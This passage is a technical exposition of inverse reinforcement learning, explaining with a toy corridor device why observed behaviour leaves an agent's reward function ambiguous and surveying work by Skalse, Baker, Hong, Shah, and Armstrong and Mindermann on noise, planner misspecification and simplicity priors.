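| Histories of a perfect maximizer | The same, and nearly everything about states it never visits |
| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories from the start | Shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards for steps no agent can reach |
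| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole histories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole histories, plus scaling by a positive number |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

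Noisy comparisons of short stretches reveal the most because they can compare a single step with no step. If β is 1 and the step has a reward of 1, the person will prefer the step with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent of the time. The observer can calculate the reward from this frequency.

A person who never makes mistakes prefers the step every time, whether its reward is 1 or 100, and so reveals less about the reward. This can matter for practical decisions. Suppose a task ends after one step and has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an average reward of 1.5, which is better than the middle outcome. If the rewards are instead 0, 1 and 1.5, the toss averages only 0.75 and the middle outcome is better. Error-free comparisons of histories are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to choose between the toss and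 the middle outcome. Comparisons of lotteries could settle the choice, because the person would then be judging the coin toss itself.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information from errors depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so errors are not generally helpful. The observer can infer a reward from the 73 percent figure only because the formula gives how often each kind of mistake should occur. The researchers acknowledge that real demonstrations rarely follow this formula.

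The entry for a perfect maximizer also assumes that it takes every optimal action some of the time. This rules out the reward of zero, since a device with that reward would sometimes press each of the buttons. But our corridor device always presses Stay in cell 3, although pressing Right against the wall would leave it in the same place. Under this assumption, no reward for arriving in cells fits the device's behavior. An observer would have to conclude that pressing Right there has a lower reward than pressing Stay, when the device may only have a habit of pressing Stay.

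### Continuous states and agents that value randomness

Skalse and colleagues proved their results for finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended part of the classification to much more general spaces, including continuous positions and forces. Their agents act for a fixed number of steps and are *entropy-regularized*, which means they maximize total reward plus a bonus for randomness. They therefore spread their choices over all available actions instead of always taking the best one.

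They found that the behavior of such an agent fixes its reward up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in places the agent has zero probability of visiting. The second exception hardly matters in a corridor with three cells. But if a device can stop anywhere along a wall, the probability that it stops at exactly 1.5 metres may be zero, and its behavior then does not constrain the reward there.

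The proof also constructs a reward function directly from the policy. Let w be the weight of the randomness bonus and p the probability of an action in a given state (or its probability density, if the actions are continuous). The reward w ln p makes the policy optimal, and any other reward that produces the policy differs from it by potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic, because the agent can maximize it, together with the bonus, without considering later steps. Like the fines for wrong presses in the corridor, it gives more reward for actions the agent is more likely to take. So for these agents too, any goal an observer proposes is equivalent to one that merely restates the policy.

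None of this applies to a perfect maximizer without a randomness bonus. It gives most actions zero probability, so ln p is undefined for them, and many more rewards fit its behavior.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward function. Skalse and colleagues proposed treating the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer.

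Suppose an engineer wants to build a second device that behaves like the first in the same corridor. Any of the rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (5, 0, 10) will do, because a device that maximizes any of them ends up in cell 3. A reward of zero won't, since every policy maximizes it. Most of the data in the table are good enough for this purpose, but error-free comparisons of histories sometimes aren't, as the coin toss showed. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitating someone, which doesn't require knowing their true intentions, from learning what they prefer, which does.

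Using an inferred reward in a slightly changed environment is also risky. If somebody repairs the slippery floor, pressing Right in cell 2 always moves the device to cell 3. With a reward of 1 for moving, it goes there as before. With −20 for moving and 21 for slipping, it would lose 20 by moving and then earn 1 a step, which is worth only 9. It therefore never enters cell 3, although the two rewards produced identical behavior before the repair.

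Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the repair changes the probabilities of an action's results, then for any average value we choose, some reward that fits the old behavior gives the action that value. The proof covers both perfect maximizers and Boltzmann-rational agents. It depends on allowing the reward for an action to vary with its result, as it did when the device slipped. An engineer who excluded such rewards would have a better chance of predicting what the device will do on the repaired floor. But the device's behavior on the slippery floor gives no reason to exclude them, so the engineer needs some other reason to think that slipping doesn't itself earn the device reward.

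## The view that goals can be inferred once assumptions are stated

Many psychologists and computer scientists think that people infer goals the way a doctor diagnoses the cause of a fever. The doctor can't deduce the cause from the temperature alone, because flu, malaria and many other illnesses produce the same reading. She can still make a diagnosis by considering how likely each illness is to cause such a fever and how common each one is where the patient has been. On this view, a goal is a hidden cause of behavior, and several goals can fit the same behavior just as several illnesses can fit the same fever.

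In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described how people might infer goals from actions. They tested a fuller version of this account in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They compare the inference to vision. A graphics program calculates an image from a scene, whereas someone looking at the image has to work back to the scene. Similarly, planning leads from a goal to actions, and an observer works back from the actions to the goal.

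### Bayes' rule for goals

The rule for working backwards is

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that a system with this goal would act as this one did. The observer has to assume a planner to calculate the likelihood. The sign ∝ means that we multiply the two factors for each candidate goal, then rescale the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the actions.

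Suppose the candidate goals for the corridor device are being in cell 3, being as far to the right as possible and being in cell 2, each with rewards from 0 to 1. We assume the device is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it usually picks good presses but often makes mistakes. It starts in cell 1 and presses Right, Right and Stay. If its goal is to be in cell 3, these presses have probabilities of 0.552, 0.659 and 0.422, which multiply to 0.153. The table gives the results for all three goals, first with equal priors and then with the second goal twice as probable as each of the others.

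| Goal | Rewards | Likelihood | Posterior (equal priors) | Posterior (unequal priors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in cell 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.153 | 51.7% | 37.0% |
| As far right as possible | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.117 | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| Being in cell 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.026 | 8.7% | 6.2% |

The first goal fits slightly better than the second because waiting in cell 2 would be a worse mistake under that goal. After one run, the prior still determines which goal is more probable. If the device does the same thing ten times, the evidence favors the first goal by a factor of about 14, and its posterior probability is about 88 percent even with the unequal priors.

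This depends on the device making mistakes. Suppose instead that it maximizes perfectly and chooses at random between equally good presses. The likelihood is then 0.5 for each of the first two goals, since Stay and Right are equally good in cell 3, and 0 for the third. The observer can rule out the third goal, but if they started out thinking the second goal twice as likely as the first, they will still think so after a million runs. The same is true of a noisy device if the candidates differ only by potential shaping.

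The likelihoods also depend on the assumed size of the rewards. If the rewards for the second goal were (0, 1, 2), its likelihood would be 0.228 and it would be ahead even with equal priors. The posterior only compares the goals on the list, so it doesn't show whether any of them fits the behavior well. Under the best of our three candidates, ten identical runs have a probability of about 7 in a billion, which ought to make an observer doubt the assumed planner.

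An observer who can't decide between the goals can still make predictions by averaging over them. If somebody adds a fourth cell at the right-hand end, a device in cell 3 will press Right with a probability of 21 percent under the first goal, 54 percent under the second and 10 percent under the third. Weighting these by each goal's posterior probability after one run, starting from equal priors, gives 33 percent. This is less definite than "the device wants to be in cell 3", but an engineer can use it to set odds on the device pressing Right.

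### Margins, entropy and priors

Ng and Russell's largest-margin method picks (0, 0, 1) for the corridor, because its margins over the next-best presses add up to 1.9, compared with 1.45 for (0, 0.5, 1) and 1.4 for (0.5, 0, 1). The method assumes that the recorded policy is optimal, and it needs a limit on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward would double every margin. It also assumes that the alternatives are clearly worse under the true goal. One reason to believe this is that a device that sometimes makes mistakes would make fewer of them if they lost more reward, so a flawless record is evidence of large margins. This is an argument from likelihood, though, and it doesn't apply to a device that never makes mistakes.

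*Maximum entropy* methods aim to describe behavior without assuming more than the records show. Suppose we know only that a device presses Right 60 percent of the time. It might press Left the other 40 percent and never press Stay, or divide the 40 percent equally between Left and Stay. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. The first case has an entropy of 0.67. The method chooses the second because its entropy of 0.95 is the highest that fits the 60 percent. We can then infer rewards by assuming that the probability of a press is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Right is three times as likely as either of the others, so its reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

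So despite its modest starting point, the method attributes a particular pattern of mistakes to the device. It also assumes that the observer recorded the right quantities. Someone who had recorded how often the device presses Left would have a different constraint and might infer different rewards. Maximum entropy determines which probabilities to use, but not which of the rewards that produce them is the true one, so the observer still cannot detect potential shaping.

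When a task has many steps, the maximum entropy planner differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational one, and Skalse and Abate give formulas for both. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but it evaluates each action as if it would make none later. A maximum entropy agent, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, takes its own later randomness into account. Their example is a choice between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the passenger makes every connection. A passenger who allows for missing a connection may sensibly take the direct train, and an observer who assumes the wrong planner could conclude that she dislikes changing trains.

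Bayesian methods assign a probability to every candidate goal instead of choosing one, so they show how much uncertainty the behavior leaves about the goal. They require a prior, which explicitly favors some goals over others before any evidence comes in. The other two methods do this less explicitly, through a limit on the size of rewards or a choice of what to record. Maximum entropy is still more popular in practice. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, attribute this to how well it handles large and complicated environments.

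### Experiments on judging the goal of a dot

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgments follow Bayes' rule. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze. The maze was a grid of 17 by 9 squares with a wall and three places marked A, B and C. The researchers told the viewers that each dot was an intelligent alien moving toward a goal, and that aliens couldn't pass through walls. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot reached its goal, and the viewers rated how likely each marked place was to be that goal.

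The viewers took account of what the dot could have done instead. In some mazes, a gap in the wall was a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall anyway, viewers thought early on that B was less likely to be its goal than when it took the same path around a solid wall.

In the second experiment, another group of 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been at some earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched the same alien reach one marked goal from one or more starting points. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would take a direct path or a detour through a place it might have been visiting on purpose.

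Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with three Bayesian models. In all three, the dot was a noisy planner that preferred short paths, but the priors over goals differed. In a fourth model, the dot's goal was whatever it had last moved toward. The table gives the correlations between people's judgments and each model's predictions, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next path |
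|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These correlations are impressive, although the 0.97 in the first column is less so next to the simplest model's 0.96. Most of the animations had one obvious interpretation, and every model inferred it. The models differed mainly on a few paths where the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. No single prior did best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people first work out what kind of goal best explains all the paths they have seen. They calculated that the winning prior in each experiment also best explained the dots' movements. Their suggestion is plausible, but they did the calculation after seeing which prior won.

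They acknowledge that infinitely many goals fit any behavior, and that a goal with enough stops on the way can fit any path exactly. Their priors therefore give each complicated goal a low probability. Suppose a commuter has a 50 percent chance of having a regular errand on the way home, that the errand is equally likely to be at any of 100 places, and that someone without an errand would wander past the market with a probability of 1 percent. When we first see him pass the market, the two explanations are equally probable, at 0.5 × 0.01 each. If he passes it again the next day, the errand is 100 times as probable as two random detours, because we only have to assume the errand once. Viewers in the third experiment reasoned similarly and were more confident of a stop when several paths from different starting points went through the same place.

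However, agreement between people and a model doesn't show that the people are right. If a program predicted astrologers' forecasts with a correlation of 0.97, we would learn how astrologers think but not whether their forecasts are right. The "aliens" in these experiments were dots whose destinations and routes the researchers had chosen, so a viewer who answered "A" could be right about the researchers' choice but not about what the dot wanted, because it wanted nothing. The instructions also told viewers to treat the dots as agents, so the experiments couldn't test whether people can recognize when something has no goal. Other research that Baker and colleagues cite suggests that adults get a strong impression of minds from moving shapes even when told not to interpret the shapes that way.

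The judgments would probably be accurate about walkers who take short paths to places they want to reach. Baker and colleagues think navigation may be one of the areas where human planning comes close to rational, but evidence for this has to come from how people actually walk.

### A short-sighted device

Suppose the assumed planner is wrong. The device's rewards for cells 1, 2 and 3 are (5, 0, 10), but it only considers the next step. In cell 1 it can get 5 by staying or 0 by moving to cell 2, so it always stays. In cell 2 it moves right, and in cell 3 it stays.

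The device doesn't cross from cell 1 to cell 3. If cell 2 is worth nothing, an observer who assumes the device plans perfectly must conclude that cell 1 is worth at least 90 percent as much as cell 3, when it is actually worth half as much. The observer has mistaken short-sightedness for a preference, and further observation will only make the observer more confident in that mistake.

An observer who knows that the device is short-sighted can correctly conclude that cell 3 is worth at least as much as cell 1, and cell 1 at least as much as cell 2. A far-sighted device would reveal less, because it crosses to cell 3 whether its rewards are (5, 0, 10) or (0, 5, 10). The short-sighted device stays in cell 1 in the first case and leaves in the second.

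Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects in simulations of demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions, they calculated the exact posterior and measured its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. If the observer had the correct planner and a long enough record, every kind of irrationality but one was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

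One of their tests involved a simulated driver who has to merge into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars in every case. The observer's log loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from treating the four as equally likely. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough to her, and the observer's log loss fell to 0.690.

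These gains disappeared when the observer wrongly took an irrational demonstrator for a noisy but unbiased one. The observer could then do worse than by ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. A wrong assumption about how the demonstrator plans can make an observer confident of the wrong reward, whereas the prior still gives the right one some probability. But Chan and colleagues found that in many cases the observer needed to know only the kind of irrationality, not its exact strength. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was short-sighted, but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness, also did better than one who assumed unbiased noise.

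### Whether small mistakes stay small

No model of human planning will ever be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues proved one result that suggests it does and another that suggests it doesn't.

First, a tiny error in the assumed planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed planner and any finite set of records, there is a possible demonstrator who is as close to the assumed one as we like and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest distance possible. The proof uses a demonstrator who behaves as the planner predicts except in a tiny range around each recorded action. She strongly favors those actions,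 but only if she has one particular reward. The ranges contain all the records but are too narrow to change her overall behavior much. A real person would be like this only by a remarkable coincidence, and Hong and colleagues think it unlikely in practice.

The second result excludes such demonstrators by assuming that the probabilities of actions vary smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes someone choose an action less often, raising it further must not make them choose it more often again. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average difference between the assumed and actual probabilities of actions. So improving the planner lowers the limit on how wrong the reward can be. But Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates the log-concavity assumption.

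They also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was a single number, the pad's horizontal position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts would probably infer the wrong position. To represent better and worse models of the players, the researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it in varying proportions with a nearly optimal pilot. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is encouraging, but inferring what somebody wants is much harder than inferring one number.

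Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues judge how similar two rewards are by their numerical distance, which is a poor measure. For example, (0, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.01, 0) are very close but send the device to different cells, while (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 100) are far apart and send it to the same one. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the records best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

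Skalse and Abate instead compared rewards by which policies they favor, and worked out exactly which errors are harmless for each standard planner. In the corridor, an observer who assumes that the device is Boltzmann-rational will always infer that the press it makes most often is the best one. So if the device does make the best press most often, the observer will get the best policy right, even if the device's mistakes follow some other formula. A wrong value of β is also harmless, because it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not which press is best.

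Other errors are much more serious. Skalse and Abate found that even a slight mistake about the discount factor, or about the probabilities of an action's results, can lead to very large errors in the reward. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.89. The observer then considers it harmless to add 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′, and

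0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets cancels along every path, but the last term does not. If cell 2 has a potential of −1,000 and the others have a potential of 0, the device gets an extra reward of 10 every time it arrives in cell 2. A second device built to maximize this reward using the correct discount factor would go to cell 2 and stay there. If the observer's mistake were a tenth as large, a potential ten times as large would have the same effect.

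Hong and colleagues proved a seemingly contradictory result, that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, but they assumed that only one reward fits, which rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every reward that fits, including ones with enormous potentials that few people would take seriously, so their result shows what could go wrong, not what usually will. Someone whose prior favors small rewards, or who assumes that rewards depend only on the cell, is much safer, but because of that assumption rather than the device's behavior.

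### Learning the planner from data

We could try to learn the planner from behavior too, instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that could represent many planners. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who doesn't know that people underestimate how long things take might conclude that the student wanted to miss it.

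Their 12 simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also made random mistakes. The researchers inferred a reward function, planned optimally for it, and calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan would earn. For the last column of the table, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000.

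| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Noisy but unbiased | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Noisy and tempted by nearby rewards | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Ignoring noise gave the worst result, since an observer who expects no mistakes has to explain each one as something the demonstrator wanted. Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either wrong planner, but the network was inaccurate. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning formula earned 98.1 percent, against 86.9 percent for the learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that at the time this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of flexibility, though better networks than those of 2019 could reduce it.

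A more lasting difficulty would be obtaining the 7,000 known rewards if the demonstrators were people. Researchers would have to infer the rewards from what people do or say, which would require already knowing those people's biases. Chan and colleagues gave this as a reason for using simulations, in which the true reward is known because somebody programmed it.

Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. When they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, which built in an initial assumption that demonstrators are nearly rational, it earned 85 or 86 percent on average, depending on the training method. Without this step, one method earned −3.9 percent and the other 2.6 percent.

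The version that earned only 2.6 percent was the best at predicting behavior. When the walls were moved but the rewards stayed in place, it predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the same method with the rational starting point. It also earned exactly 2.6 percent for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred rewards had little to do with any of them. This may therefore be an extreme case, but an observer who chose between the two versions by how well they predicted actions would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

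## The view that simplicity is not enough and value judgments are needed

When Shah and colleagues tried to learn a planner and its rewards together from behavior alone, their network did well only if they first trained it to imitate a rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already proved that an observer needs some such starting point. If the planner is unknown, behavior puts no limit on what the reward function might be. Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that simplicity is not enough here, and that observers also need "normative assumptions".

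### Any reward with any behavior

They assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and its environment, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The unknowns are the reward function R and the planner p, which produces the policy p(R) from R. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, and each compatible pair is a possible explanation of the behavior.

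Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

A planner that ignores the goal hardly counts as a planner, but excluding such planners changes very little. Suppose the corridor device's only possible goals are to be in cell 1, cell 2 or cell 3. A planner assigns one of the 27 policies to each goal, so there are 27³ = 19,683 planners. For each goal, 27² = 729 of them produce the recorded policy. If all planners are equally probable, the recorded policy therefore has a probability of 1/27 under every goal, and Bayes' rule leaves the observer's prior unchanged. Removing the planners that return the same policy for all three goals leaves 728 that produce the recorded policy for each goal, so the odds stay the same.

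So the observer can learn about the goal only by giving some planners more weight than others. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a formula. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and nobody can calculate it without the prior P(p).

### Seeking cell 3 or hating it

Some of the unwanted explanations have a simple relation to the sensible one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel:

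−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

In the corridor, the obvious explanation is that the device gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in cell 3, and its planner finds the policy with the highest total (pressing Stay if there is a tie). The flipped explanation is that the device gets −1 for each step that ends in cell 3, and its planner finds the policy with the lowest total. Under the flipped explanation, the device still goes straight to cell 3 despite the penalty. It collects −9 starting from cell 1 and −10 starting from cell 2 or 3, although it could get 0 from any cell by ending every step outside cell 3.

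Few people would take the second explanation seriously, but no button press is evidence against it. A longer corridor wouldn't rule it out either, because the two pairs produce the same policy there too.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three further pairs, which they call degenerate. Each encodes the whole policy in either the planner or the reward and leaves the other almost empty. The last column of the table shows how much less reward the device gets than the best it could get, starting in cell 3.

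| Pair | What the planner does | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Finds the highest total | 1 for each step ending in cell 3 | 0 |
| Sign-flipped | Finds the lowest total | −1 for each step ending in cell 3 | 10 |
| Indifferent | Makes the recorded presses, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each recorded press | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each recorded press | 10 |

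The greedy pair rewards the device for the presses it is programmed to make, and the same kind of reward makes a twitching robot a maximizer. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer wants to allow for mistakes, which also allows explanations in which the device does everything wrong.

### The price of acting on the wrong reward

Suppose an engineer wants to build a second device that brings about whatever the first one wants. The second device's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible total, measured by the first device's true reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies machines that may misread their own rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann took a result about regret from this paper, which implies that whatever the second device does, its regret may be at least half of the worst possible.

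The proof compares each reward function R with its opposite. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the opposite is 1 − R, which reverses every preference. Each step earns a total of 1 under the two functions together, so a policy's totals under them always add up to the same number, T. The proof then uses the R with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. A policy that collects G under this R has a regret of M − G. Under 1 − R it collects T − G, when it could have collected T − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more, and M − m is the worst regret that any policy can have.

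In the corridor, the goal of being in cell 3 has the rewards (0, 0, 1), and its mirror image has (1, 1, 0). If the second device starts in cell 2, moves to cell 3 and stays there, its regret is 0 under the first goal and 10 under the second. It could hedge by alternating between cells 2 and 3. With the discount factor of 0.9, it would then collect 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.3, under the first goal and about 4.7 under the second. The best possible total is 10 in both cases, so its regrets would be about 4.7 and 5.3. But it would lose the full 10 if the true goal were to be in cell 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's thesis, proves a similar bound for the proportion of the attainable reward that a policy loses. In its simplest example, the reward is for being in one of two states, but nobody knows which. Alternating between them loses half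 of the attainable reward, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the engineer will probably lose anything. If there is a one in a million chance that the device's goal is to avoid cell 3, that possibility adds only 0.00001 to the expected regret of going there. Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, because they had assumed no connection between observed and true rewards. Whether the engineer should worry about the mirror image depends on whether the engineer has a good reason to consider it improbable.

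### Measuring simplicity

Simplicity seems like a good reason to prefer one account of a system's goal over another. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 can't rule out that the next is 37, but a simplicity prior favors 10. Similarly, one might hope that "it wants to be in cell 3 and is good at getting there" is simpler than rival explanations of the same behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. This length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for their preferred pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann need a condition that excludes such languages.

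A language is *c-reasonable* if converting any planner-reward pair into one of its degenerate or sign-flipped versions never lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. The conversions use a few simple operations, which include applying a planner to a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into an indifferent planner, turning a policy into a reward for its own actions, and negating a planner and its reward.

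The proof that degenerate pairs are simple now takes three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the policy π, and suppose its shortest program has K bits.
2. Extend this program so that it applies p to R, which gives π, and then turns π into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. In a c-reasonable language, the shortest program for the new pair has at most K + c bits.
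3. It also has at least K bits, because no compatible pair is simpler than (p, R). The indifferent pair is therefore within c bits of the simplest.

The same proof works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The complexity of the sign-flipped pair is within c bits of that of the original pair, because flipping the signs again restores the original.

This much is a theorem about c-reasonable languages. The claim that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c is semi-formal, because Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c has to be. But it is hard to doubt, since, as they point out, finding the action with the highest reward needs only a short loop, and changing a sign needs even less code.

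A difference of c bits can still matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. A pair 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less probable. The theorem doesn't establish whether the sensible pair is longer or shorter than the degenerate ones. If it were the simplest, it could be much more probable than the others under this prior.

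The prior helps much less with the sign flip. In a program that maximizes rewards, disliking cell 3 takes one more minus sign than liking it. But control engineers usually minimize costs, and in their notation liking cell 3 takes the extra minus sign. Since the notation determines which preference is simpler to write, that simplicity is not evidence about the device.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to remove the problem. One alternative adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This slightly penalizes the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for each available button, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two halves to be about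 equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that somebody could then use the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest. They only sketch their proof about running time and argue the rest informally.

### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

A simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair over a sensible one only if the sensible one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they conjecture that any reasonable explanation of a human policy has a complexity well above the minimum. They say that formalizing "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem. Instead of a proof, they offer three arguments for the conjecture.

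First, human irrationality is complicated. In experiments on the *anchoring bias*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to reproduce all of this, but so does every other compatible planner, including the indifferent one, because what people pay after thinking of a number is part of the policy. The argument therefore shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than its rivals, which is the conjecture.

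The second argument is better, because it concerns information that the policy lacks. The policy specifies what a shopper pays for chocolate in every situation, but not how much of that price is due to a mistake. People also differ on what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. People disagreed about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore reflects the culture, personality and recent history of whoever constructed it.

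Suppose there are 200 human habits, each of which a reasonable person could classify as either a bias or a taste. That makes 2²⁰⁰ reasonable pairs of a planner and a reward function, and for nearly all of them, specifying the pair takes about 200 bits more than specifying the policy. But a few pairs could still have short descriptions. If the shortest program for someone's behavior applies a planner to a reward function, then making it print that planner and reward function adds almost nothing to its length. Similarly, you can't tell from a list of the first million square numbers that somebody made it by squaring, but the shortest program for the list probably contains the squaring rule.

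Armstrong and Mindermann's third argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behavior. They call this indicative rather than a proof, but it may be even weaker evidence than they suggest. Nobody has found a short program for human behavior either, so the failure is little evidence about which of the two programs is longer.

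Armstrong (2020) mentions in *Learning human preferences* that parts of the brain reuse other parts for different purposes, which supports the conjecture better. The moral preference for purity, for example, recycles some of the emotion of disgust. If preferences and biases share machinery, the shortest program for a person's behavior probably won't contain a separate reward function that the person would recognize. A typical chess program, by contrast, has a rule for scoring positions and a procedure for searching through moves, and the two together are much shorter than a list of its moves in every position. So the conjecture is probably true of people and false of many machines. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the whole argument proves too much, since it seems to work just as well against using simplicity to find the laws of physics.

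The problem raised by the sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even for the chess program, the explanation that it wants to lose but is as bad as possible at losing is about as short as the explanation that it wants to win.

### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These priors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, concern which reward functions are more likely and what counts as approximately rational.

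The first half of this conclusion follows from the proofs, at least for the sign flip. The second half follows only if "observation" means observing behavior. Someone who touches a hot stove also feels the pain. She knows both what she wanted and what she did, so she can learn something about her own planner, as Shah and colleagues' network could when they gave it the true rewards. She still has to assume that other people resemble her, but that is an assumption about psychology and could be false.

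Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions. In their version, the person's behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". But a man's desire for a cigarette is a fact about him, even if nobody ought to give him one. Inferring his desire from his behavior means inferring one fact from another that is easier to observe. An "ought" comes in when somebody decides to act on his desire.

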